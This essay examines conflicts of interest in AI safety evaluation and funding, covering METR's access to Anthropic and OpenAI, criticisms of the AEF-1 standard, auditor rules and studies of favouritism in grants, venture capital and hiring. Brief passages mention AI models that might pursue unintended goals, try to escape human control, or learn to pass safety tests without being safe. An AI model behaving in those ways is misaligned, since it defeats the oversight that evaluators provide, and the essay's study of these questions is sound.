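In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should be independent, meaning they should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. An evaluator married to an Anthropic researcher who holds no shares could meet both conditions.

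OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar pledge, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but thought the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. METR now has a role at two rival companies, so it has to consider its staff's friendships at both. A friend at OpenAI could also influence someone evaluating Anthropic.

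### The rules for financial auditors

Gyges's comparison with accountants is mostly right, though the rules are less strict about friendship than Gyges implies. Auditors of US public companies, which now include Anthropic, must follow Rule 2-01 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-X. The rule covers the people who work on an audit, those who supervise them, and some other partners at the firm. If one of them has a spouse, equivalent partner, parent, child or sibling who helps prepare the client's accounts or oversees its financial reporting, the whole firm loses its independence. A brother in the client's sales team would usually not affect the firm's independence.

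Friends, former housemates and people who are casually dating are not on this list. But under the rule's general test, a firm is also not independent if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that it could not judge impartially. METR's own test is very similar, except that failing it leads to mitigation or disclosure, while an audit firm that fails the investor test can't do the audit.

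In 2016 the Commission used the rules to charge Ernst & Young over two audit partners who were too close to clients, and the firm paid $9.3 million to settle. One was in a romantic relationship with the client's chief accounting officer. The other had become too friendly with a client's chief financial officer and had spent heavily on entertaining him and his family.

| Auditor's tie to someone responsible for the client's accounts | Does the rule name it? | Would it fail the reasonable-investor test? |
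|---|---|---|
| Spouse or equivalent partner | Yes | Yes |
| Parent, child or sibling | Yes | Yes |
| Other romantic partner | No | Very likely |
| Close friend | No | Possibly, depending on how close |
| Former housemate | No | Depends on how close they were and how long ago |

So Gyges's claims about dating and about managers are well supported. The rule covers managers because they control the auditor's career. The claim about having once lived together is weaker. METR as a whole would not necessarily have to withdraw, either. Audit firms have thousands of employees, many of whom must have friends and relatives at clients, and the firms keep those people off the clients' audits. METR could do the same, but it has far fewer people to choose from.

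Unlike an audit firm, which is paid by its client, METR has not accepted money from AI companies. It does use large amounts of free computing on their models, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. Apollo Research, another evaluator, generally asks companies to pay a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the results and recuses anyone with a financial interest in the company under evaluation. Apollo's published rules deal with money and the accurate reporting of research, so they would cover a researcher who owns shares in OpenAI more clearly than one whose partner works there.

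Auditors also have detailed accounting standards, which limit how far friendship can influence the result. If an accountant ignores a missing $10 million, another accountant can point to the rule that was broken. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, pointed out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI safety has no similar standards. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether a model that passes a safety test has only learned to pass the test. An evaluator can therefore call a risk "low" when a less friendly colleague would have called it "moderate" without breaking any rule, and may have no idea that friendship made a difference.

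### AEF-1 and Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Evaluators have started to write standards for themselves. The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of twelve organisations, including Transluce, which founded and chairs it. The forum's September 2026 open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, called for evaluators to have full editorial control and to disclose and mitigate potential conflicts of interest. It also said that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any reward depend on their findings.

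AEF-1, a standard of about 19 pages with a checklist, sets more detailed requirements. Transluce's *Governance* page dates it to December 2025, and METR fills in the checklist for its own reports. In November 2026, Bak-Coleman criticised the forum's members for their links to AI companies and to effective altruist donors, asking how people would feel if oil companies' investors funded the groups that inspected oil companies. People involved in the forum pointed him to AEF-1, but he was not reassured. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published that December, Bak-Coleman (2026) went through the standard's clauses looking for gaps.

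Bak-Coleman began with a story about two siblings, Ann and Andy, who start an AI company with their father's money. Andy gives Ann his shares and leaves to found an evaluation organisation, which their father's charity funds. While he is evaluating the company, Ann offers him a job at four times his salary. He writes a favourable report and takes the job. Bak-Coleman argued that no specific question in the AEF-1 checklist would catch any of this.

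The employment question on the AEF-1 checklist covers only people who work for the company, or for a direct competitor, while working on the evaluation. It misses someone who left the company last month or hopes to join it next month. Bak-Coleman contrasted this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which requires authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. One of his examples is Tom Cunningham, who moved from OpenAI to METR and helped with a METR report that covered OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not list his recent job at OpenAI.

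This criticism is sound, and a question about the past few years would fix most of the problem. In his most striking example, Bak-Coleman reported that one of the evaluators in METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, while the checklist answer on simultaneous employment was "No". That answer was correct, so the question was too narrow. But he learned of the job talks from METR's own disclosures in the same report, which went beyond what the checklist question required.

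Disclosure was still a mild remedy. Audit firms and US federal agencies generally take people off work that affects a company they are negotiating to join. Readers who learn about the job talks can't tell whether, or how much, the talks affected the assessment. METR would have avoided this problem by replacing the evaluator.

Under AEF-1, the company being evaluated must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. Bak-Coleman noted that this clause does not stop a competitor from having such control. His example was Goodfire, one of OpenAI's four assessors, in which Anthropic invested in 2025. He added that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire, and that another clause would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it. This gap seems less serious than the one on employment because readers would learn about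 the investment. It also creates the opposite risk, that an evaluator will be too harsh on its investor's rival.

When American heart specialists write treatment guidelines, a panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may discuss the relevant recommendations but may not vote on them. A safety evaluator could similarly let someone with a friend at a rival of the lab being evaluated explain the technical evidence while colleagues write the conclusion.

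AEF-1 has a general requirement that evaluators clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Bak-Coleman thinks it is too soft on family, friends and colleagues. He mentions direct shareholdings by a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependant, but Ann is none of these to Andy, who has given her his shares.

The general requirement should still cover Andy. A sister who runs the company is plainly a potential conflict, so he would break the standard if he hid the relationship. Bak-Coleman's argument is strongest for less obvious ties, where an evaluator can honestly decide that a housemate or an ex-boyfriend isn't relevant. Coefficient Giving's policy has the same weakness when it comes to housemates.

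A better checklist would include a question about whether anyone on the team has a partner, close relative, housemate or close friend at the company or one of its rivals. Evaluators could answer it without naming anyone. They might write that two of six team members have close friends on the company's safety staff, and that neither worked on the section about safeguards. This would protect the friends' privacy and give readers much more information than a statement that some staff have social ties.

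Bak-Coleman also argued that AEF-1 can't deal with an evaluator's wish to be invited back. The forum could ask evaluators to disclose the terms of their access, but only the companies can promise not to end it over a bad review. Such a promise would also make it easier for an evaluator to criticise a friend's work, since the evaluator's colleagues would not lose access as a result.

### METR's criticism of Anthropic

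METR has published criticism of Anthropic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes examined the company's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but they thought this was mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

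Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and after hearing its comments METR only made minor wording changes, added some clarifications and revised a point of method. But the review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal risk report, and the three reviewers did not have the employee-like access that Anthropic announced that month. They could criticise the company's reasoning but not look for problems it had failed to mention.

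A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November, with much more access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. This disagreement is more pointed than a complaint about weak evidence, because it concerns whether Anthropic had reached a threshold it set for itself.

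These reviews are good evidence against METR simply approving whatever its friends do, but weaker evidence against a mild bias. Suppose a reader initially thinks METR is equally likely to be unbiased or completely captured by Anthropic. If an unbiased evaluator would publish criticism this sharp 80% of the time, and a captured one only 10% of the time, the October review should reduce the reader's estimate of capture from 50% to about 11%. If the alternative is instead a mildly biased evaluator who would publish the same criticism 60% of the time, the estimate of bias falls only from 50% to about 43%.

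Both reviews also agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, which was the point that mattered most to the company. METR may well have been right. An evaluator who wanted to be fair to friends without seeming soft might reach a favorable conclusion while severely criticizing the method, but so might an evaluator with no friends at Anthropic who had looked at the same evidence.

The best way to tell these explanations apart would be to give the same evidence to a second team without personal ties to the company. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio, and the forum's letter urged companies to let evaluators publish where their conclusions differ. If the second team repeatedly rated the same risks higher than METR did, friendship would become a more plausible explanation, though differences in expertise could also explain the gap.

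## Evidence on whether ties distort grants and hiring

To find out whether a funder favours its friends, a researcher would have to compare how it treats about equally good applicants with and without ties to it. The researcher would also need to know how the projects turned out, because a grantmaker who backs a friend may be doing a favour or may know something true about the friend that the application doesn't show.

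Suppose a fund gets 400 applications, 100 of them from people with ties to its staff, and outside reviewers who can't see the names rate the two groups equally highly. The fund approves 40 of the 100 applicants with ties (40%) and 60 of the other 300 (20%). Either favouritism or inside knowledge could explain the gap. If the funded projects from applicants with ties succeed more often than the others over the next five years, the staff probably knew something the reviewers didn't. If they succeed less often, the staff probably accepted weaker projects from people they knew.

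### Why AI safety grants are hard to test

AI safety funders publish little of the data needed to test whether personal ties distort their grants. Coefficient Giving and EA Funds keep most personal ties private, and funders rarely name the applicants they reject, so outsiders have no comparison group. Success is also harder to measure than in biomedicine, where a grant usually produces papers that other scientists cite. An AI safety grant may pay for a year of training, a policy memo or research that the grantee decides not to publish.

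A test would also need many grants. If strangers' projects succeeded 50% of the time and friends' projects 35%, a study would need about 170 of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The LTFF has made more than 820 grants, which might be enough if someone scored them all and the fund disclosed which went to friends. Coefficient could run a better test because it has its investigators' lists of ties and knows whom it turned down.

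### Swedish medical fellowships

*Nepotism and sexism in peer-review* (Wennerås and Wold, 1997), the best-known study of favouritism in grants, examined 114 applicants for 20 postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council in 1995. The council had refused to release its reviewers' scores, and the study was possible only because a court ruled that year that they were official documents under Sweden's freedom of information law.

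Five reviewers on a specialist committee gave each applicant 0 to 4 points for competence, for the relevance of the proposal and for its methods. The council multiplied each reviewer's three scores and averaged the results. It also recorded when an applicant was affiliated with a committee member, who then had to stay out of the scoring. About one applicant in eight had such a tie.

Wennerås and Wold compared applicants of the same sex with similar publication records. Those with a tie got 0.22 more points for competence, about 9% of the average score. An applicant without a tie needed 67 extra "impact points" to make up the difference, when the average applicant had 40 in total. A paper earns as many impact points as its journal's impact factor, so one in *Nature* was worth about 25. Men had an advantage of almost the same size over women, so a woman with a tie scored about as well as an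 equally productive man without one.

Wennerås and Wold concluded that the recusal rule was not enough, because when a committee member with a tie to an applicant stepped aside, the "neutral" reviewers compensated by raising that applicant's scores. Other funds that rely on recusal may have the same problem. Even at EA Funds, where conflicted managers can't see the evaluation, their colleagues may still want to please someone they work with every week.

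Applicants with ties may have scored higher because they were better researchers, not because of favoritism. They had better publication records on average, and they may also have been better in ways that publications don't show. Wennerås and Wold didn't follow the applicants' later careers, so they couldn't rule this out. The estimate also depends on only about 14 people with ties, and its range of plausible values is wide, from 29 to 105 impact points.

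In 2008, Ulf Sandström and Martin Hällsten published a repeat of Wennerås and Wold's study, using later applications for Swedish medical research funding. The bias against women had reversed, but applicants with a tie to a reviewer still got a bonus of about 15%. According to Sandstrom (2011), both studies relied on committee members to report their own conflicts. An undeclared friendship would therefore have counted as no tie, which could make the measured bonus too small. Wennerås and Wold called the effect a "friendship bonus", but the tie could as easily be to a former supervisor as to a friend.

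### Reviewers at the NIH

In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), the economist Danielle Li studied grant applications to the NIH, the US medical research agency, using a measure of quality that also covered unfunded projects. She found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. On balance, the benefits of expertise "weakly" outweighed the harm from bias.

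An earlier draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li 2013), explains the method. Li linked almost 100,000 grant applications to the committees that judged them, and counted a reviewer as related to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get cited more, so a simple comparison would confuse ties with quality. Li instead compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent committee members, who serve for four years and have more influence than temporary ones. For example, two applicants at the same meeting might each have been cited by two reviewers, both permanent for one applicant but one permanent and one temporary for the other. If the applicants are otherwise similar, any difference in their chances comes from the influence of the reviewers who know their work.

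Li measured each application's quality by finding papers that matched its title and counting their citations. This worked even for rejected applications, because researchers often applied with nearly finished work and published it anyway. Li used only papers that came out too soon for the grant to have affected them.

Each additional permanent member who was related to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, the same effect as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality. But committees were also better at telling good work from bad in areas they knew. The link between an application's quality and its chance of funding was more than 50% stronger for applicants related to at least one permanent member. Li estimated that treating these applicants like everyone else would have lowered the quality of NIH-funded research by 2% to 3%.

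This is the best evidence for Habryka's argument that recusal loses expertise. However, citing an applicant's work is a very different tie from living with them. A reviewer who cites an applicant has probably read their work closely and may never have met them. A housemate may know the applicant's character well but little about their research, and may care much more about whether they get the grant. Among NIH reviewers, the gain from expertise only slightly outweighed the harm from bias, so a somewhat stronger bias could reverse that.

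Closeness doesn't always help the applicant. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research* (2016) cites a blinded experiment in which reviewers were harsher on work closer to their own. They may have seen its flaws more clearly or considered the applicant a rival.

### When an insider is worth listening to

Statisticians often measure a judge's average squared error, which is the variance of the judgements (how much they scatter) plus the square of their bias (how far off they are on average). Suppose an insider rates a friend's project with a variance of 1 and a bias of 1 point in its favour, giving an error of 1 + 1² = 2. An outsider with no bias but little knowledge of the subject might have a variance of 4, and so an error of 4, which makes the insider the better judge. If the insider's bias rises to 2 points, the insider's error becomes 1 + 2² = 5 and the outsider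 is better. Their errors are equal when the insider's bias is about 1.7 points.

A fund can use both judges by averaging their ratings. If their random errors are independent, the average has a variance of (1 + 4) ÷ 4 = 1.25 and half the insider's bias. Its total error, variance plus squared bias, is 1.5 when the insider's bias is 1 point and 2.25 when it is 2 points. Both are lower than the error of either judge alone. This supports rules that let a recused grantmaker give an opinion while somebody else assesses the project, although the outsider's rating is no longer independent if they ask the insider what to think.

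Li's draft also includes a model of when a committee should ignore a biased reviewer. Suppose projects are worth anything from 0 to 12 points, with every value equally likely, and the committee can get 8 points by spending the money elsewhere. The reviewer knows exactly what each project is worth. An unbiased reviewer recommends projects worth more than 8, which average 10. A reviewer who gains 2 points of private satisfaction from a friend's grant recommends anything above 6. Those projects average 9, so the committee should still follow the advice, even though some of them are worth less than 8. With 4 points of private satisfaction, the reviewer recommends anything above 4, and the average falls to 8, the same as the alternative. If the bias is any larger, a committee that understands it should refuse all of this reviewer's friends, so strong favouritism can hurt a grantmaker's most talented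 friends as well as strangers.

### How strangers lose out

Even an insider who is more accurate on average can push out better strangers. Suppose a fund can afford only one of two projects, one from the insider's friend and the other from a stranger. The insider rates both with a variance of 1 but adds 1 point to the friend's. The outsider rates both with a variance of 4 and no bias. The insider is closer to the truth about each project. If the random errors follow a normal distribution, the better project wins this often:

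| Which project is better | Insider decides | Outsider decides |
|---|---|---|
| Friend's, by 0.5 points | 86% | 57% |
| Stranger's, by 0.5 points | 36% | 57% |
| Stranger's, by 2 points | 76% | 76% |
| Stranger's, by 4 points | 98% | 92% |

When the insider decides, a stranger with a slightly better project loses nearly two times out of three. But a stranger whose project is far better has a better chance with the insider, who is less likely to miss how good it is. Donors might reasonably prefer the insider if a few outstanding projects matter most. The bias still hurts strangers whose projects are good but not outstanding, and they can't see why they lost.

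Perceived favoritism may discourage some people from applying. In the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017), Li said that a field that looks like an old boys' club may put off minority students and people at rural institutions before they enter it. *When the Experts Are Biased*, by Love, quotes Li as saying that researchers who expect bias may put less effort into their work and applications. A study that compares only applicants would miss this effect.

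### Investors who work with people like themselves

Success is easier to measure in venture capital, where the best investments usually end with the company going public. In *The Cost of Friendship*, Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan (2012) studied 3,510 investors who backed 11,895 companies between 1975 and 2003. They compared pairs who invested in the same company with pairs who could have done so but didn't. Two investors who graduated from the same university were 20.5% more likely to invest together, and two from the same ethnic minority were 22.8% more likely.

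When two investors backed a company together, the chance of a successful exit was 18% lower if they had once worked for the same company, 22% lower if they had been to the same undergraduate college and 25% lower if they belonged to the same ethnic minority. Ability had the opposite effect. A company was 9% more likely to go public if one of the investors had a degree from a top university, and a top degree held by the second investor added another 11%.

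Similar investors chose slightly weaker companies, but this explained little of the difference in performance. The published version, *The cost of friendship* (Gompers, Mukharlyamov and Xuan, 2016), attributes most of the difference to bad decisions after the investment and finds the effect strongest for young companies. People who are alike may agree too easily and ignore warnings from outside.

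The ties in this study were between investors, so the closest equivalent in AI safety is a grant investigator whose approver comes from the same social circle. Conflict of interest policies mostly cover ties to applicants and rarely address ties between the people evaluating a grant. The timing of the damage suggests that like-minded funders may be especially bad at noticing when a project they already support is failing. If so, renewals need at least as much scrutiny as first grants. However, a shared college is only a rough proxy for friendship, and many of these investors may barely have known each other.

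Investors have sometimes done better when they had ties to founders. *Researchers find venture capitalists do better investing in start-ups run by entrepreneurs* (2014) describes Deepak Hegde and Justin Tumlinson's study of shared ethnicity between US investors and start-up executives. Investors were more likely to choose start-ups whose executives shared their ethnic background, particularly when the chance of success was low, which looks like favouritism. Yet these investments were more likely to end in a sale or a stock market listing. Tumlinson and Hegde (2016) suggest that people may have better access to opportunities in their own social circle and know more about them.

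In *Ethnic Investing and the Value of Firms*, Hjort, Song and Yenkey (2021) found that investors on Kenya's stock exchange invested more in companies run by members of their own ethnic group and earned lower risk-adjusted returns on those shares. People who buy shares on an exchange usually have no private knowledge of the company and can't help run it, whereas venture capitalists may have both advantages. If that explains why the results for venture capitalists differ, grantmakers should ask what they have learned about an applicant's work through a friendship, because friends who never discuss research may have only the bias.

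### Referrals in hiring

Employers have better records than funders because they see how the people they hire perform. *The Value of Hiring through Employee Referrals* (2015), by Stephen Burks and colleagues, used such records from nine large firms in trucking, call centres and high technology. The firms were more likely to hire applicants referred by an employee, even though referred and other applicants had similar measured skills.

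Referred workers were about as productive as other workers on most measures and much less likely to quit, which is some evidence that they were not hired out of favouritism. Referred truck drivers had fewer accidents, and referred workers in high technology produced more patents. In trucking and call centres, where Burks and colleagues could calculate profits for each worker, referred workers earned their employers substantially more, mainly because they stayed longer and cost less to recruit.

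Given these results, it is hard to assume that AI labs hire worse people when they hire through acquaintances. The results don't show that the best applicants got the jobs, since nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. They are also weak evidence about relatives of company leaders, whom colleagues may hesitate to criticise. Employees who stay because they have friends at the company are good for profits, but in an AI safety job the same loyalty could make them slower to object to a dangerous decision.

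### A review of old LTFF grants

The closest thing to a public record of results in AI safety grantmaking is Nuño Sempere's *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021). It covers the Long-Term Future Fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019. The April round was much larger, with $875,150 for 21 grantees (Long-Term Future Fund, *April 2019*, 2019). Sempere, an independent researcher, searched briefly online for what each grantee had produced and judged whether the grant had achieved its purpose or something similarly valuable.

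| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, with about 40% of the money, did at least as well as expected. Sempere found this a little disappointing but thought it might be right for a fund that takes risks. The largest share of the money went to grants that Sempere could find very little about. Some of those grantees turned out to have done work that was unpublished or hard to find.

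Sempere reviewed the fund from outside but still left out five more grants because of a perceived conflict of interest. These grants were worth $195,000 and made up nearly a fifth of those in the review. Sempere also declined to judge cases where people had shared personal information without expecting an evaluation. This rule was considerate and stricter than many funders' rules, but it may have excluded some of the grantees with the most friends in the community.

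The review can't show whether friends of the fund's managers did better or worse than strangers, because it didn't record who had ties to the managers or cover rejected applicants. Sempere published two favourable assessments as examples but shared the rest only with some LTFF members. A bad public rating could hurt a researcher who had taken a reasonable risk, and the rating might be wrong. The LTFF's write-ups at the time disclosed some friendships, so someone with all the ratings could try to match them to those friendships, but with 23 grants only a very large difference would be noticeable.

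Sempere observed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to succeed much more often. A fund can check that kind of record without knowing the applicant. But building one often means working unpaid first, which is easier for people with savings or friends they can stay with.

### The critique of Redwood Research

In March 2023 an anonymous group calling itself Omega published *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* on the EA Forum. The group first critiqued Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021 that had received about $20 million from Open Philanthropy. The first $10 million came when Redwood had little to show beyond its founders' reputation. Omega argued that Redwood's research had been underwhelming for the money, and that poorly controlled conflicts of interest "might be partly responsible" for the size of its funding.

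According to the post, two of Redwood's leaders were or had been in relationships with an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, and a Redwood board member was married to another. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives also sat on Redwood's board. Many Open Philanthropy staff worked at the Constellation office, which Redwood then ran, and Open Philanthropy paid for the space. The post did not say who had investigated the grants or whether anyone had stepped aside.

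The critics compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. They calculated that Redwood had 3.5 times the funding and doubted that it had produced 3.5 times as much. But that figure seems to include the money for the Constellation office. Thomas, Redwood's chief executive at the time, objected that about a third of the $20 million had paid for the office. Omega accepted this and suggested using $14 million. Without the office, Redwood had roughly $7 million a year against the Berkeley group's $3 million, about 2.3 times as much. Berkeley also pays many of its researchers as doctoral students, at perhaps a quarter of a Redwood engineer's salary, so a dollar buys more hours of work there.

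Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, replied that the critics' method would make any ambitious research look bad in its early years. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but taken too long to realise its approach wasn't working. Another commenter said it is normal and responsible for a funder to take a seat on a grantee's board. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, could not see how else to spend $20 million to get more good research of that kind. Omega answered that Open Philanthropy could have given more to academics, or made 20 one-year grants of $100,000 to young researchers and expanded the best projects. The small grants would have cost only $2 million at first and given strangers a chance to prove themselves.

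As one reader complained, the replies focused much more on the research than on the personal ties. *Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a response on the EA Forum, objected that anonymous accusations are easy to abuse. The critics had warned readers not to assume they were unbiased or had nothing to gain, but because they were anonymous, readers could not tell whether they worked for a competitor. The critics said signing the post would have been professionally unwise. This is believable in a field with one dominant funder, and it means the people who know most about a conflict of interest may be the least able to discuss it openly.

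The critics' most convincing argument was that Redwood had less reason than other labs to publish its work for funders, because its main funder already knew its plans through personal contact and a shared office. A close tie can therefore improve the funder's judgement while making it harder for everyone else to check. The funder may also have influenced Redwood. According to Omega, Thomas wrote that two senior people at Open Philanthropy had raised the idea of growing faster, and that this now looked like a mistake.

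None of this establishes that Redwood got more funding because of the relationships. Omega itself offered another explanation, that Open Philanthropy was much more optimistic about some lines of research than others. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and the FTX Future Fund also funded Redwood, though their grantmakers moved in similar circles. Redwood later did influential work on AI control, which aims to get useful work safely from models that may be trying to cause harm. That work makes the early funding look better than it did in 2023, but it doesn't show whether an unconnected group with the same talent would have been offered $10 million at the start.

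### The Charity Commission's inquiry

The Charity Commission for England and Wales has examined conflicts of interest at Effective Ventures UK, CEA's umbrella charity. The regulator opened its inquiry in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed. One of the charity's trustees was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and another was an unpaid adviser to the FTX Future Fund.

The Charity Commission's *Charity Inquiry* (2024) found that these roles had made it unclear when the two were acting for the charity and when for the FTX Foundation. The charity's governing document had rules on conflicts of interest, but trustees and staff got no formal training or guidance on recognising or reporting them. New trustees didn't have to disclose potential conflicts until October 2022, the month before the collapse. The Commission concluded that this had exposed the charity to risk.

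The inquiry found no evidence that conflicts over the FTX Foundation's money went unmanaged or that any trustee acted against the charity's interests. After the collapse, the other trustees kept two trustees out of discussions and decisions about the bankruptcy. Both resigned during the inquiry, and the charity returned about $4.2 million. Effective Ventures (2024) welcomed the report as a finding of no wrongdoing. That description is fair but incomplete, because the statement put more weight on the trustees' quick response than on the weak rules that came before it.

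The Commission could demand documents from the trustees and third parties, and did so several times, so its finding carries more weight than a journalist's failure to find evidence. But the inquiry dealt with professional ties, and its job was to protect the charity that received the money, which isn't harmed when a friendly donor gives it too much. Other applicants to the FTX Foundation might have lost out, and the inquiry did not examine whether they had a fair chance.
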